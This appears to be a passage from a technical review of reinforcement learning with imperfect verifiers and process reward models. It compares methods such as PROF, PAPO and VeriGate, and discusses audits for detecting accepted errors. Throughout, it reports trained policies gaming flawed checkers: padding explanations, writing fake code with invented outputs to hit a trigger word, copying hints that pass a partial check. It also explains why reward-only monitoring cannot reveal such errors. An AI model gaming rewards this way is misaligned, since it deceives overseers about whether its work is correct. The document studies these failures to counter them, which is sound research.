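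The control experiments are better evidence that the step scores help. Discarding rollouts at random did only slightly better than GRPO, and choosing them by their number of steps lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 47.6. PROF also improved RAFT++, a method that learns only from right answers. Standard RAFT++ with eight rollouts per problem averaged 37.75, and it averaged 39.29 when PROF chose four of the eight.

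PROF works even with a weak PRM. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the two versions averaged 51.0 and 50.5. Tiwari and colleagues' policy pushed the same PRM's scores above 0.8 while the policy's accuracy stayed near zero. PROF uses the PRM as a filter, only to rank rollouts that the answer check has already sorted, so a high PRM score can't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

The LLaMA result suggests that filtering wrong answers can reduce accuracy. Filtering only the right answers raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but filtering both right and wrong answers lowered it by 0.9. Ye and colleagues suggest that the PRM's scores are less reliable for a policy that writes differently from the Qwen models the PRM was trained on.

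Discarding answers that are marked wrong but have strong steps may have two opposite effects. It prevents GRPO from penalising good reasoning when the checker has failed to recognise correct work, but it also removes a deserved penalty when the solution is wrong and merely reads well. The less reliable the PRM, the more often the second effect will occur. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that a wrong outcome almost always comes with a faulty process, so few of the discarded answers may contain sound reasoning.

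### Effects on reasoning

Ye and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the trained models' correct answers to the test problems. It found flaws in 8% of those from the GRPO model and 6% of those from the PROF model. Distinguishing these rates with 95% confidence would require about 1,250 answers from each model, and the researchers do not report how many they audited.

The larger change seems to have happened without the filter, since ordinary GRPO training already brought the rate down to 8%. The 26% and 8% come from different sets of problems, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, the fall doesn't fit well with the researchers' view that outcome rewards improve answers without reliably improving reasoning. On these problems, valid reasoning may have been the easiest way to earn more reward.

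They also applied Monte Carlo estimation to both models' solutions. On problems both models solved, completions from PROF's steps reached the right answer more often, by 9.2% on MATH-500 and 37.4% on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems. This suggests PROF's steps are more useful, but not necessarily more valid, because a completion can recover from a mistake. PROF also writes more steps, and any extra steps after the hard part of a problem would raise its average.

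### Why adding the two rewards can fail

Adding the step scores to the outcome reward lowered accuracy for all three policies. The 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score, and the variety in its output fell towards zero.

In these experiments, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while the step scores could add at most 0.8, so every right answer stayed ahead of every wrong one. But this doesn't help when all the rollouts are wrong. Suppose four wrong solutions have average step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their rewards differ only slightly, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the differences into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO then reinforces the wrong solution with the highest step score more than it would reinforce a right answer in a group where half the rollouts succeed.

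*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by subtracting the wrong solutions' average process score from each wrong solution's score. Wrong solutions as a group then gain nothing from high process scores, but one that scores higher than the others can still gain relative to them.

Adding the rewards sometimes works. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter data-analysis model with a reward that weighted the outcome and the average step score equally. It outperformed a model trained on the outcome reward alone, reaching 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench. Its output also stayed more varied than that model's.

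Two features of their set-up may explain the difference. Their PRM, DataPRM, can run code to check a step against the data, so convincing text alone is less likely to earn a high score. And if DataPRM's score for the last step conflicts with the outcome, the outcome replaces that score.

### Scoring the process only among right answers

Another way to protect the outcome reward is to compare the quality of reasoning only among rollouts with right answers. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, use GPT-OSS-20B as the process evaluator. It sees a reference solution and gives each right answer 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor issues or 1 for fully correct reasoning. The method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization, calculates two advantages and adds them:

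$$A_i=\frac{r_i^{\text{out}}-\mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}}+\frac{r_i^{\text{proc}}-\mu_C^{\text{proc}}}{\sigma_C^{\text{proc}}}$$

The first term compares all rollouts. The second uses only C, the set of right answers, and is zero for wrong ones, so a wrong solution gains nothing from being well written.

In the earlier group of six right answers and two wrong ones, the judge might give the right answers scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.

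| Rollout | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, score 1 | +0.58 | +0.65 | +1.23 |
| Right, score 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| Right, score 0 | +0.58 | −1.96 | −1.39 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

PROF would drop the right answer with flawed reasoning, whereas PAPO penalises it almost as much as a wrong answer. This discourages flawed reasoning more strongly, but it also does more harm when the judge wrongly rejects sound reasoning. With groups of eight rollouts, which Tan and colleagues used, a right answer always ranks above a wrong one, but this is not guaranteed for larger groups. If eight of 16 rollouts are right and the judge rejects only one of those eight, that one gets −1.65, while the wrong answers get −1.

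With Qwen2.5-7B, PAPO's best OlympiadBench score during training was 51.3%, compared with 46.3% for GRPO (both averaged over three runs). GRPO's accuracy later declined to 43.0%, while PAPO's kept improving. PAPO also had the higher average with each of the five models tested.

Much of the benefit seems to come from groups in which every answer is right. These become common as the policy improves, and GRPO learns nothing from them. By the end of training, 69% of GRPO's rollouts had an advantage of zero, compared with 44% of PAPO's. To check that the judge's verdicts mattered, Tan and colleagues replaced them with random scores, and the resulting policy did worse than GRPO's. Scoring right answers by length raised accuracy to 47.0%, but it then fell to 40.5%.

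How the rewards are combined also matters. With the process score alone, accuracy reached 44.0% and later collapsed to 2.4% as the policy's answers grew longer. Multiplying the process score by the outcome reward prevented the collapse, but accuracy reached only 46.7%. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the difference between right and wrong outweighs most differences in quality. PAPO avoids this by normalising the two scores separately.

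Human annotators agreed with the judge on 94.6% of the right answers in a test sample. But the sample came from the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the trained policy had learned to exploit the judge. Self-checks appeared in 47.7% of PAPO's solutions, compared with 22.7% of GRPO's. That could reflect better habits or a style that the judge scores highly. The accuracy results also don't show how many right answers still had flawed reasoning.

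Penalising flawed successes may also remove useful training signal early on, when they can be the only successes available. *FAPO* (2025) therefore makes the effect of the penalty depend on how well the policy is doing. Training starts to discourage flawed successes once the ratio of right to wrong answers reaches

$$\frac{2}{\lambda}-1$$

where λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the change comes when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Until then, a penalised success still earns more than the average rollout.

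### Letting the answer check decide whenever it can

A PRM can instead serve as a fallback. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when a group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers, and takes the training signal from the PRM only when all the answers are wrong. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the group average.

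The effect of this gate is clear in the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over six benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8.

| Form of the PRM reward | PRM on every problem | PRM only when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

With a single score per rollout, adding the gate raises the average by 16.7 points. Giving each step separate credit then adds only 1.1 points. Restricting when the PRM has influence therefore matters more here than the form of its reward.

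The headline gains over GRPO, about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, are averages of relative changes. In percentage points, the gains are only 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the 12% comes from the larger model solving one more of the 30 AIME problems, which counts as an improvement of nearly 50%.

VeriGate also uses the PRM to choose the most promising solution when all of them are wrong, which is where the PRM is hardest to check. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained with VeriGate scored 0.142 on a second PRM, compared with 0.033 for a policy trained on the first PRM alone. But both policies reached the right answer in fewer than 2% of cases, so the higher score could reflect partial progress or text that both PRMs tend to score highly.

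Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing if the credit for every step in a group rises by the same amount. The proof does not cover a policy that adds needless steps to one rollout. If each step scores 0.8, the first step gets credit of 4 in a five-step solution and 8 in a ten-step solution. The same weakness led Gao and colleagues' policy to write needless steps, though the gate limits it to groups in which no rollout succeeds.

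The methods differ mainly in when the process evaluator can affect training.

| Method | Some answers right | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | Changes every reward | Sets the differences in reward | Sets the differences in reward |
| PROF | Chooses which rollouts to keep | No learning signal | No learning signal |
| PAPO | Separates the right answers by quality | No learning signal | Sets the differences in reward |
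| VeriGate | No influence | Sets the differences in reward | No learning signal |

PAPO is better for reducing flawed successes because it acts on them directly. VeriGate doesn't act on them, since it follows the answer check whenever any rollout succeeds. PROF reduces them only if the group contains enough correct answers to choose from.

### Making the step scores predict the outcome

Disagreement can also fall if the PRM's scores have a fixed mathematical relationship to the final result. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call this approach conditional reward modelling. Their model estimates h(t), the chance that step t is the first to make the solution go wrong, given that the earlier steps were sound. The chance that a solution of T steps reaches the right answer is then

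$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-h(t)\right)$$

and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)). If three steps have risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the solution has a 68% chance of being right. The step rewards are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, and their sum, −0.38, is the logarithm of 0.68.

No step can earn a positive reward, so the policy can't increase its reward by padding. In the researchers' experiments, policies trained on two other kinds of PRM learned to repeat themselves while their accuracy fell, but the policy trained on the new rewards did not. Without an answer check, it averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary PRM and 42.2% for Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule.

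The rule could still reward a policy for writing too little, as the Qwen PRM did when Tiwari and colleagues' policy wrote only an opening sentence. Experiments with the rule did not show this collapse, but the formula alone does not prevent it.

The method also assumes that if the final answer is right, every step is sound, which in Ye and colleagues' terms sets e to zero. It therefore labels every step as sound even when a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and training on these labels teaches the model to approve such solutions. The method may be useful when no answer key is available, but it is a poor choice for detecting right answers reached through bad reasoning.

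### What filtering costs

Of these methods, PROF most obviously needs extra compute, because it discards half of the rollouts it generates. Ye and colleagues estimate training compute by counting one unit for generating a rollout and three for training on it, plus the compute used by the PRM. If scoring a rollout also takes one unit, GRPO with four rollouts uses 16 units per problem. PROF uses 28, since it generates and scores eight and trains on four. They therefore compared PROF with a GRPO run that trained on all 16 of its rollouts. With the same estimated compute, PROF scored almost two points higher, with its largest gains on problems that the untrained model never solved. The extra sampling therefore seems worthwhile in mathematics, but it would be more demanding for agents whose rollouts take minutes or hours.

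The loss of unusual but valid solutions is harder to measure. The filter discards 44% of correct answers with sound reasoning, which does little harm if they resemble the ones it keeps. But if the PRM always gives low scores to a particular method, training never reinforces that method, and it becomes rarer as the model learns to favour the alternatives. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that PROF could amplify a PRM's bias towards certain patterns of reasoning or languages. An accuracy benchmark would not reveal this as long as the favoured methods solved the problems.

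This filtering is especially risky for tasks that require trial and error. Qiu and colleagues studied data-analysis agents that made a mistake, such as guessing the wrong name for a column, then learned from the error message and reached the right answer. General-purpose PRMs often gave these mistakes very low scores, so a filter like PROF would tend to discard such rollouts and keep those in which the agent happened to guess correctly. DataPRM instead gives correctable mistakes a score of 0.5, halfway between a correct step and a fatal error.

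The same researchers found that filtering can also hurt when the samples are for training a PRM. They tried three ways of removing inconsistent examples from DataPRM's training data, then used the trained model to choose among 16 solutions. Accuracy was 40.89% without filtering and between 39.34% and 40.00% with it. The differences are small, but they suggest that cleaner data did not make up for the lost variety. With four solutions to choose from, however, one of the filters raised accuracy from 37.11% to 38.00%.

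The filter can also become a target of optimisation, even though its scores never enter the reward. Because the PRM selects which successes to reinforce, the policy gradually learns to write in the style that the PRM scores highly. Suppose 20% of right answers contain needless restatements that earn them the highest scores. If PROF keeps the two highest-scoring of six right answers, about 54% of those it keeps will contain restatements, rising to about 83% if it keeps the top two of 12.

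Ye and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They raised the number of rollouts per problem from four to 16 while still training on four. Accuracy first rose and then fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. When they filtered only correct answers, accuracy began to fall later, after 12 rollouts. More sampling therefore does not always improve the filter, and the filter's strength needs to be tuned against a quality measure that does not depend on the PRM.

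Keeping a few low-scoring right answers at random would weaken the pressure toward high PRM scores and preserve some unusual methods. If people read samples of these answers and of the highest-scoring ones and find flaws about equally often in both, the filter is no longer selecting for sound reasoning. People should also read a sample of the discarded answers that were marked wrong, because some may be correct, and discarding them unread leaves the mistakes in the answer key in place for every later rollout.

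## Experiments that track an imperfect verifier against an exact one

Most of the studies so far had to estimate how far a reward had drifted from the truth, using a panel of judges or people who read the solutions. A few researchers have instead chosen tasks so small and regular that a program can compute the true reward for every rollout. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used such a program to score both a decision and the reasons behind it in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They damaged an exact verifier in seven known ways, trained a policy on each damaged version, and recorded the exact verifier's score throughout training.

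### A task with exactly checkable reasons

The task uses access rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the tool, the destination and the number of earlier violations. The first matching rule in a list allows or blocks the request. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and must explain the decision in two to four sentences.

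Suppose a rule blocks interns from sending passwords to public websites. If no earlier rule interferes, the role, the payload and the destination settle the decision, whatever the other seven features are. These three features form a minimal sufficient reason, because together they guarantee the decision and no smaller subset of them does. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can try every combination and list all the minimal reasons.

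The true reward compares these reasons with the features that an explanation cites. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason. Recall R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision, the reward is

$$r^*=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, so it earned 0.55.

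Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier, then measured the true reward on 96 requests under rules it had not trained on. Every run started from a policy that scored 0.731. Two numbers separated by a comma in the last column come from runs with different random seeds.

| Fault in the verifier | What it does | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
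| None (control) | Gives the exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, and ignores extra ones | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards covering a minimal reason, and ignores extra features | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited | 0.080 | 0.821 |
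| Noise, 15% | As above | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | As above | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the current rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model reader | Uses Claude Haiku to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Selection error is the chance that a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring. Measuring it requires a prepared set of explanations that includes faithful, incomplete and padded ones, but no policy.

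### What each fault did to the policy

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led to reward hacking. With the sufficiency verifier, the policy's measured reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell to 0.667. It had learned to cite nearly everything, and by the end of the two runs it cited 7.5 and 8.6 features on average, compared with about four in the control runs. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a length monitor would have missed the change. With the recall-only verifier, the policy padded its explanations in the same way and finished with a measured reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

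The outcome-only verifier caused a different failure. Because the prompt states the decision, almost every explanation repeated it correctly and earned full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the rollouts in the group had the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. Its true reward stayed close to the starting value, while training on the exact reward raised it by 0.14 on average. Many of the policy's explanations were outcome-only passes, but it had not gamed the reward to get them. This is an extreme case, and an outcome check would provide more training signal if the policy had to work out the decision itself.

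Random noise did more harm than Arunkumar and colleagues' term for it, dilution, suggests. At 30%, the policy ended up about as bad as the hacked ones. The noise applies to each feature separately, so even a 15% rate changes the set of cited features in about 80% of explanations:

$$1-0.85^{10}\approx 0.80$$

But the noisy verifiers scored the policy below its true reward, so nobody would have mistaken these runs for successes.

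The verifier with outdated rules also scored the policy far too low, yet the policy improved about as much as the controls. GRPO-style training compares rollouts with each other, and this verifier still ranked most of them correctly. The language-model reader did no measurable harm in its single run, but it only identified which features an explanation mentioned, and the exact program did the rest. The result therefore does not show that a language model can safely judge the reasoning as a whole.

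### What survived replication

The researchers summarised the damage, meaning the shortfall in true reward compared with the controls, as

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differed. The slope β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They fitted the formula to 13 finished runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software, the slopes were 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula cannot predict how much damage a verifier will do.

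The sufficiency verifier again did damage in all ten new comparisons, and the damage was statistically clear in seven. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The size of the trainable part of the model, its numerical precision and the compression of the other weights did not explain the difference. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed almost no damage at first, but the damage rose to 0.087 after longer preparatory training made the model better at the task. A bad verifier may therefore appear safe when the policy is weak.

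A test on five real access policies gives less support to the researchers' interpretation. The hacked model still cited nearly every feature, which they describe as damage hidden by a good overall score. But by their own definition of the true reward, padding did no measurable harm in this test. The model's precision was 0.702, compared with 0.701 before reinforcement learning, and its overall score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error.

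### Error rates and kinds of error

J, introduced in the opening section, is 1 minus the sum of a verifier's false positive and false negative rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that J determines the direction and strength of the expected learning signal when errors are random. Any value above zero favours right answers, so policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that inverted the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained on correct rewards. When 50% of rewards were inverted, making J zero, the policy did not learn, so its improvement at 40% depended on the remaining signal.

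J does not fully predict how training will turn out, even when errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted rewards, although J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, which contain no information about correctness. Researchers disagree about whether the gain came from memorised test problems, habits from pretraining or something else. False positives can also do more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a coding experiment with J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

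J fails more seriously when the policy can trigger an error. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker was exact except that it accepted any response containing a chosen word.

| Word that earns the reward | Final accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact checker) | 85.6% | Ordinary working |
| "Certainly" | 64.3% | The word, then mostly correct working |
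| "python" | 0.6% | Imitation code with an invented output |

For the sum above, the policy trained with the "python" trigger wrote plausible code and reported an output of about −33.05. The correct answer is 79.637. The trigger led the policy to write code instead of doing the arithmetic, whereas "Certainly" can come before a correct solution. But once nearly every response contains "Certainly", all the rewards are the same and the policy stops improving.

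These tasks and models differ from those in the experiment with inverted rewards, so the losses are not directly comparable. But complete collapse can follow even when the false positive rate starts very low, so a J near 1 before training doesn't rule it out. A verifier can even become more dangerous when it makes fewer errors. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on both sides of the right answer only caused a plateau, while accepting them on one side could cause a collapse. This may be because a one-sided error rewards the policy for moving steadily away from the right answer.

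The weak unit tests described in the opening section did less harm on average, but the harm was uneven across tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, nearly half of the reward for wrong approvals went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that a check before training could identify. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong approvals.

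### Errors that many problems share

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for why some errors spread during training and others do not. They used 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and a tiny model with about 102,000 parameters. Only 100 two-digit responses are possible, so they could calculate each one's exact probability at every step.

For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, which leaves the false positive rate unchanged. Before training, about 12.8% of rewarded responses were wrong. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training lowered that share to 2.5%. When all problems had the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16.0% across ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56%. The effect was much clearer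 with GRPO, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

The explanation is that all the problems share the model's parameters. If the verifier accepts "00" as an answer to one problem, training makes "00" more likely on other problems too. If it rejects "00" elsewhere, training makes it less likely everywhere. The balance depends on where the model already tends to give that answer:

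$$u_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\text{weighted probability of the wrong answer where the verifier accepts it}}{\text{weighted probability of the wrong answer on all problems}}$$

The weights measure how strongly training on one problem affects the answer to another. To a first approximation, training on the other problems makes the wrong answer more likely when the weighted share of them on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate, and less likely when the share is lower. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "00" on ten problems and the verifier accepts it on six, so the share is 0.6. Training makes "00" more likely while the pass rate is 40% but less likely once it reaches 80%. An error can therefore become more common early in training and less common later.

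Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model to confirm that shared parameters were responsible. The number of problems sharing an error then no longer mattered. The formula gives only a direction, because other influences on the wrong answer were about as large and the outcome also depended on the learning rate.

This changes which faults to repair first. In another experiment, the researchers started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. They then repaired either the shared error or all the specific ones. Both repairs remove the same number of wrong approvals, but accuracy reached 98.7% after repairing the shared error and 90.9% after repairing the specific ones. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The measured reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so someone watching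 only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

A KL penalty did not solve the problem. It holds the policy close to its starting mixture of right and wrong answers, which helps only if training would make that mixture worse. When each error succeeded on only one problem, a strong penalty kept training from removing the errors and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest their result could reconcile studies of real models. The bugs that weak unit tests miss usually differ from task to task, whereas an agent that learns to overwrite the test file can cheat on every task. This is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured the weighted share in those studies.

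### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues worked out exactly when a rising reward hides a decline. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so its only mistakes are false positives. Let p be the share of responses it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q). Writing a dot for the rate of change, the policy becomes less correct while its reward rises whenever

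$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted responses get worse, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 75% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 50% to 56%. The reward improves, but correct responses fall from 35% to 33% of all responses.

The initial mix of responses can determine whether correct or wrongly accepted responses are more common after training. In the simplest case, one prompt has three possible responses: one correct, one wrong but accepted by the imperfect verifier, and one rejected. If the wrongly accepted response starts out more common than the correct one, training widens the gap.

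A similar pattern appeared in a contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which the policy chooses one response to each prompt and immediately receives a reward. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the responses. When 10% of those accepted responses were wrong, correctness rose with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These percentages are not general thresholds, because changing only the features of the rejected responses changed whether correctness declined.

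### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Two versions of a training run could differ only in whether all the responses that the verifier accepts are correct. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, and training never uses the true verdicts, so the prompts, responses, rewards and parameter updates are identical. A monitor that relies only on this record must reach the same conclusion in both versions about whether the verifier accepted wrong responses, so it will be wrong about one of them.

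Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove three limits. Without other information, no monitor can reliably detect whether accepted errors exist. Even if they are known to exist, no monitor is guaranteed to identify them. And no automatic correction is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct responses, because the record would be the same if the right and wrong accepted responses were swapped.

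The proof rules out treating a rising reward, or any other statistic calculated from rewards alone, as evidence of correctness. Monitoring is still possible with knowledge that the reward does not contain. For example, someone who knows arithmetic can rule out the version in which 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 is −33.05. TRACE, the test that cuts reasoning short, relies on the assumption that a policy should not be able to answer a hard problem almost immediately. Process evaluators also bring outside knowledge, so they can detect errors that the verifier accepted.

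### Correcting the update with audits

An audit determines whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to change the training update. Let g be the gradient of the probability of acceptance, and h the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises that probability fastest. Simply subtracting a multiple of h from the update to reduce accepted errors can also make correct responses less common, because the two share parameters.

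Their method first removes the part of h that would change acceptance:

$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

Here u is the correction added to the ordinary update g, and λ sets its strength. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so if the correction doesn't change the total probability of acceptance, any probability it removes from accepted errors must move to accepted correct responses. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors, they become less common and correct responses become more common.

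The invented gradients g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.3), in arbitrary units, illustrate the difference for λ = 8.

| Update | Accepted errors | Correct responses | Total acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Subtracting 8h | −2.22 | −0.78 | −3.00 |
| Projected correction | −0.22 | +1.22 | +1.00 |

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake in the earlier pairs, so copying the hint earned the reward. Earlier training had shown the model correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. The results table gives averages on new problems after 20 rounds of training.

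| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Subtracting h, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Projected correction, all audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Subtracting h, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing every accepted response raised correctness on a separate set of problems to 85.0% after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for subtracting h alone. The projection made the process faster but did not improve the final result.

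Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only about 72 audits per run. Conditions were unusually favourable, however. The audits were always right, and more than half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, so the first audits found plenty of errors to correct. If only 1% had been wrong, 72 random audits would have found none about half the time:

$$0.99^{72}\approx 0.49$$

### Which rollouts to audit

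Random audits of accepted rollouts are the best starting point because they can find errors that nobody expected. If auditors look only at cases where the process and outcome evaluators disagree, they will miss every error that both approve. A smaller sample of rejected rollouts is also useful because Moya and colleagues' method assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work, but real checkers often do.

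Auditors can still give more attention to suspicious cases, provided that every accepted rollout has some chance of selection and they correct for the unequal chances. Suppose the verifier accepts 4,000 rollouts and a process evaluator objects to 200 of them. Auditors read half of those 200 and find 60 errors, then read 5% of the other 3,800 and find four. Each of the 60 errors stands for two, and each of the four stands for 20:

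$$\frac{60\times 2+4\times 20}{4000}=5\%$$

Without the correction, the audits would suggest an error rate of 22%. The four errors from the larger group account for 80 of the estimated 200 errors, although the process evaluator objected to none of the four. Moya and colleagues weight audited errors the same way when they estimate h. Very small chances of selection produce large weights, which make the estimates unreliable.

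Li and colleagues' results suggest grouping the verifier's errors by cause and first fixing those that let the same habit earn rewards on many problems, even if unrelated bugs account for more errors. The prepared explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues used can reveal some of these weaknesses before training. For other tasks, the equivalent is a set of padded, empty and irrelevant responses, together with any words or formats that might trigger approval.

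### When to pause or roll back a run

A run should pause when the measured reward is rising but audited correctness has fallen by more than chance would explain. With 200 random audits at each of two checkpoints, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 10 percentage points, so a larger fall is a good reason to stop. If one habit suddenly spreads, such as citing every feature, extra audits are justified before correctness has clearly fallen. A run should also pause if nearly all the rewards in each group are equal, as with the outcome-only verifier, because the model is then using compute without learning.

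How often to audit depends on how quickly the policy can change. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, 20 rounds of GRPO eliminated almost all correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which an exact checker periodically replaced Egashira and colleagues' faulty one. With the exact checker used every ten steps, training that had otherwise plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

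After a pause, the run can return to the saved checkpoint with the best audited correctness. Resuming with the same verifier would recreate the same incentive, so the verifier needs repair first. However, the verifier may not be at fault. In an early version of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, which did not limit the size of updates, one policy fell to 0.401 even though it was trained on the exact reward. A short comparison run with more reliable rewards or smaller updates can help distinguish a bad verifier from unstable training.

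### Keeping a separate auditor

If the auditor is exact, like the verifier in the control runs, audit correction doesn't conflict with the earlier advice to keep a second judge out of the reward. But most auditors have blind spots. The projected correction preserves total acceptance, so it may move probability from errors the auditor catches to errors the auditor misses. The auditor's results would then improve just as they would if the probability had moved to correct answers.

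Correcting the policy and measuring its progress therefore require separate auditors, preferably with different information or methods. The measuring auditor can be slower and more thorough because it needs to check only a sample. The panel in the rubric study had a similar role, tracking exploitation without contributing to the reward. If the measuring auditor's verdicts decide which checkpoints are kept, they still have some influence on the policy, because repeated selection favours policies whose errors the auditor cannot detect. A final test by an evaluator that was not used in training or checkpoint selection can expose some of those errors.
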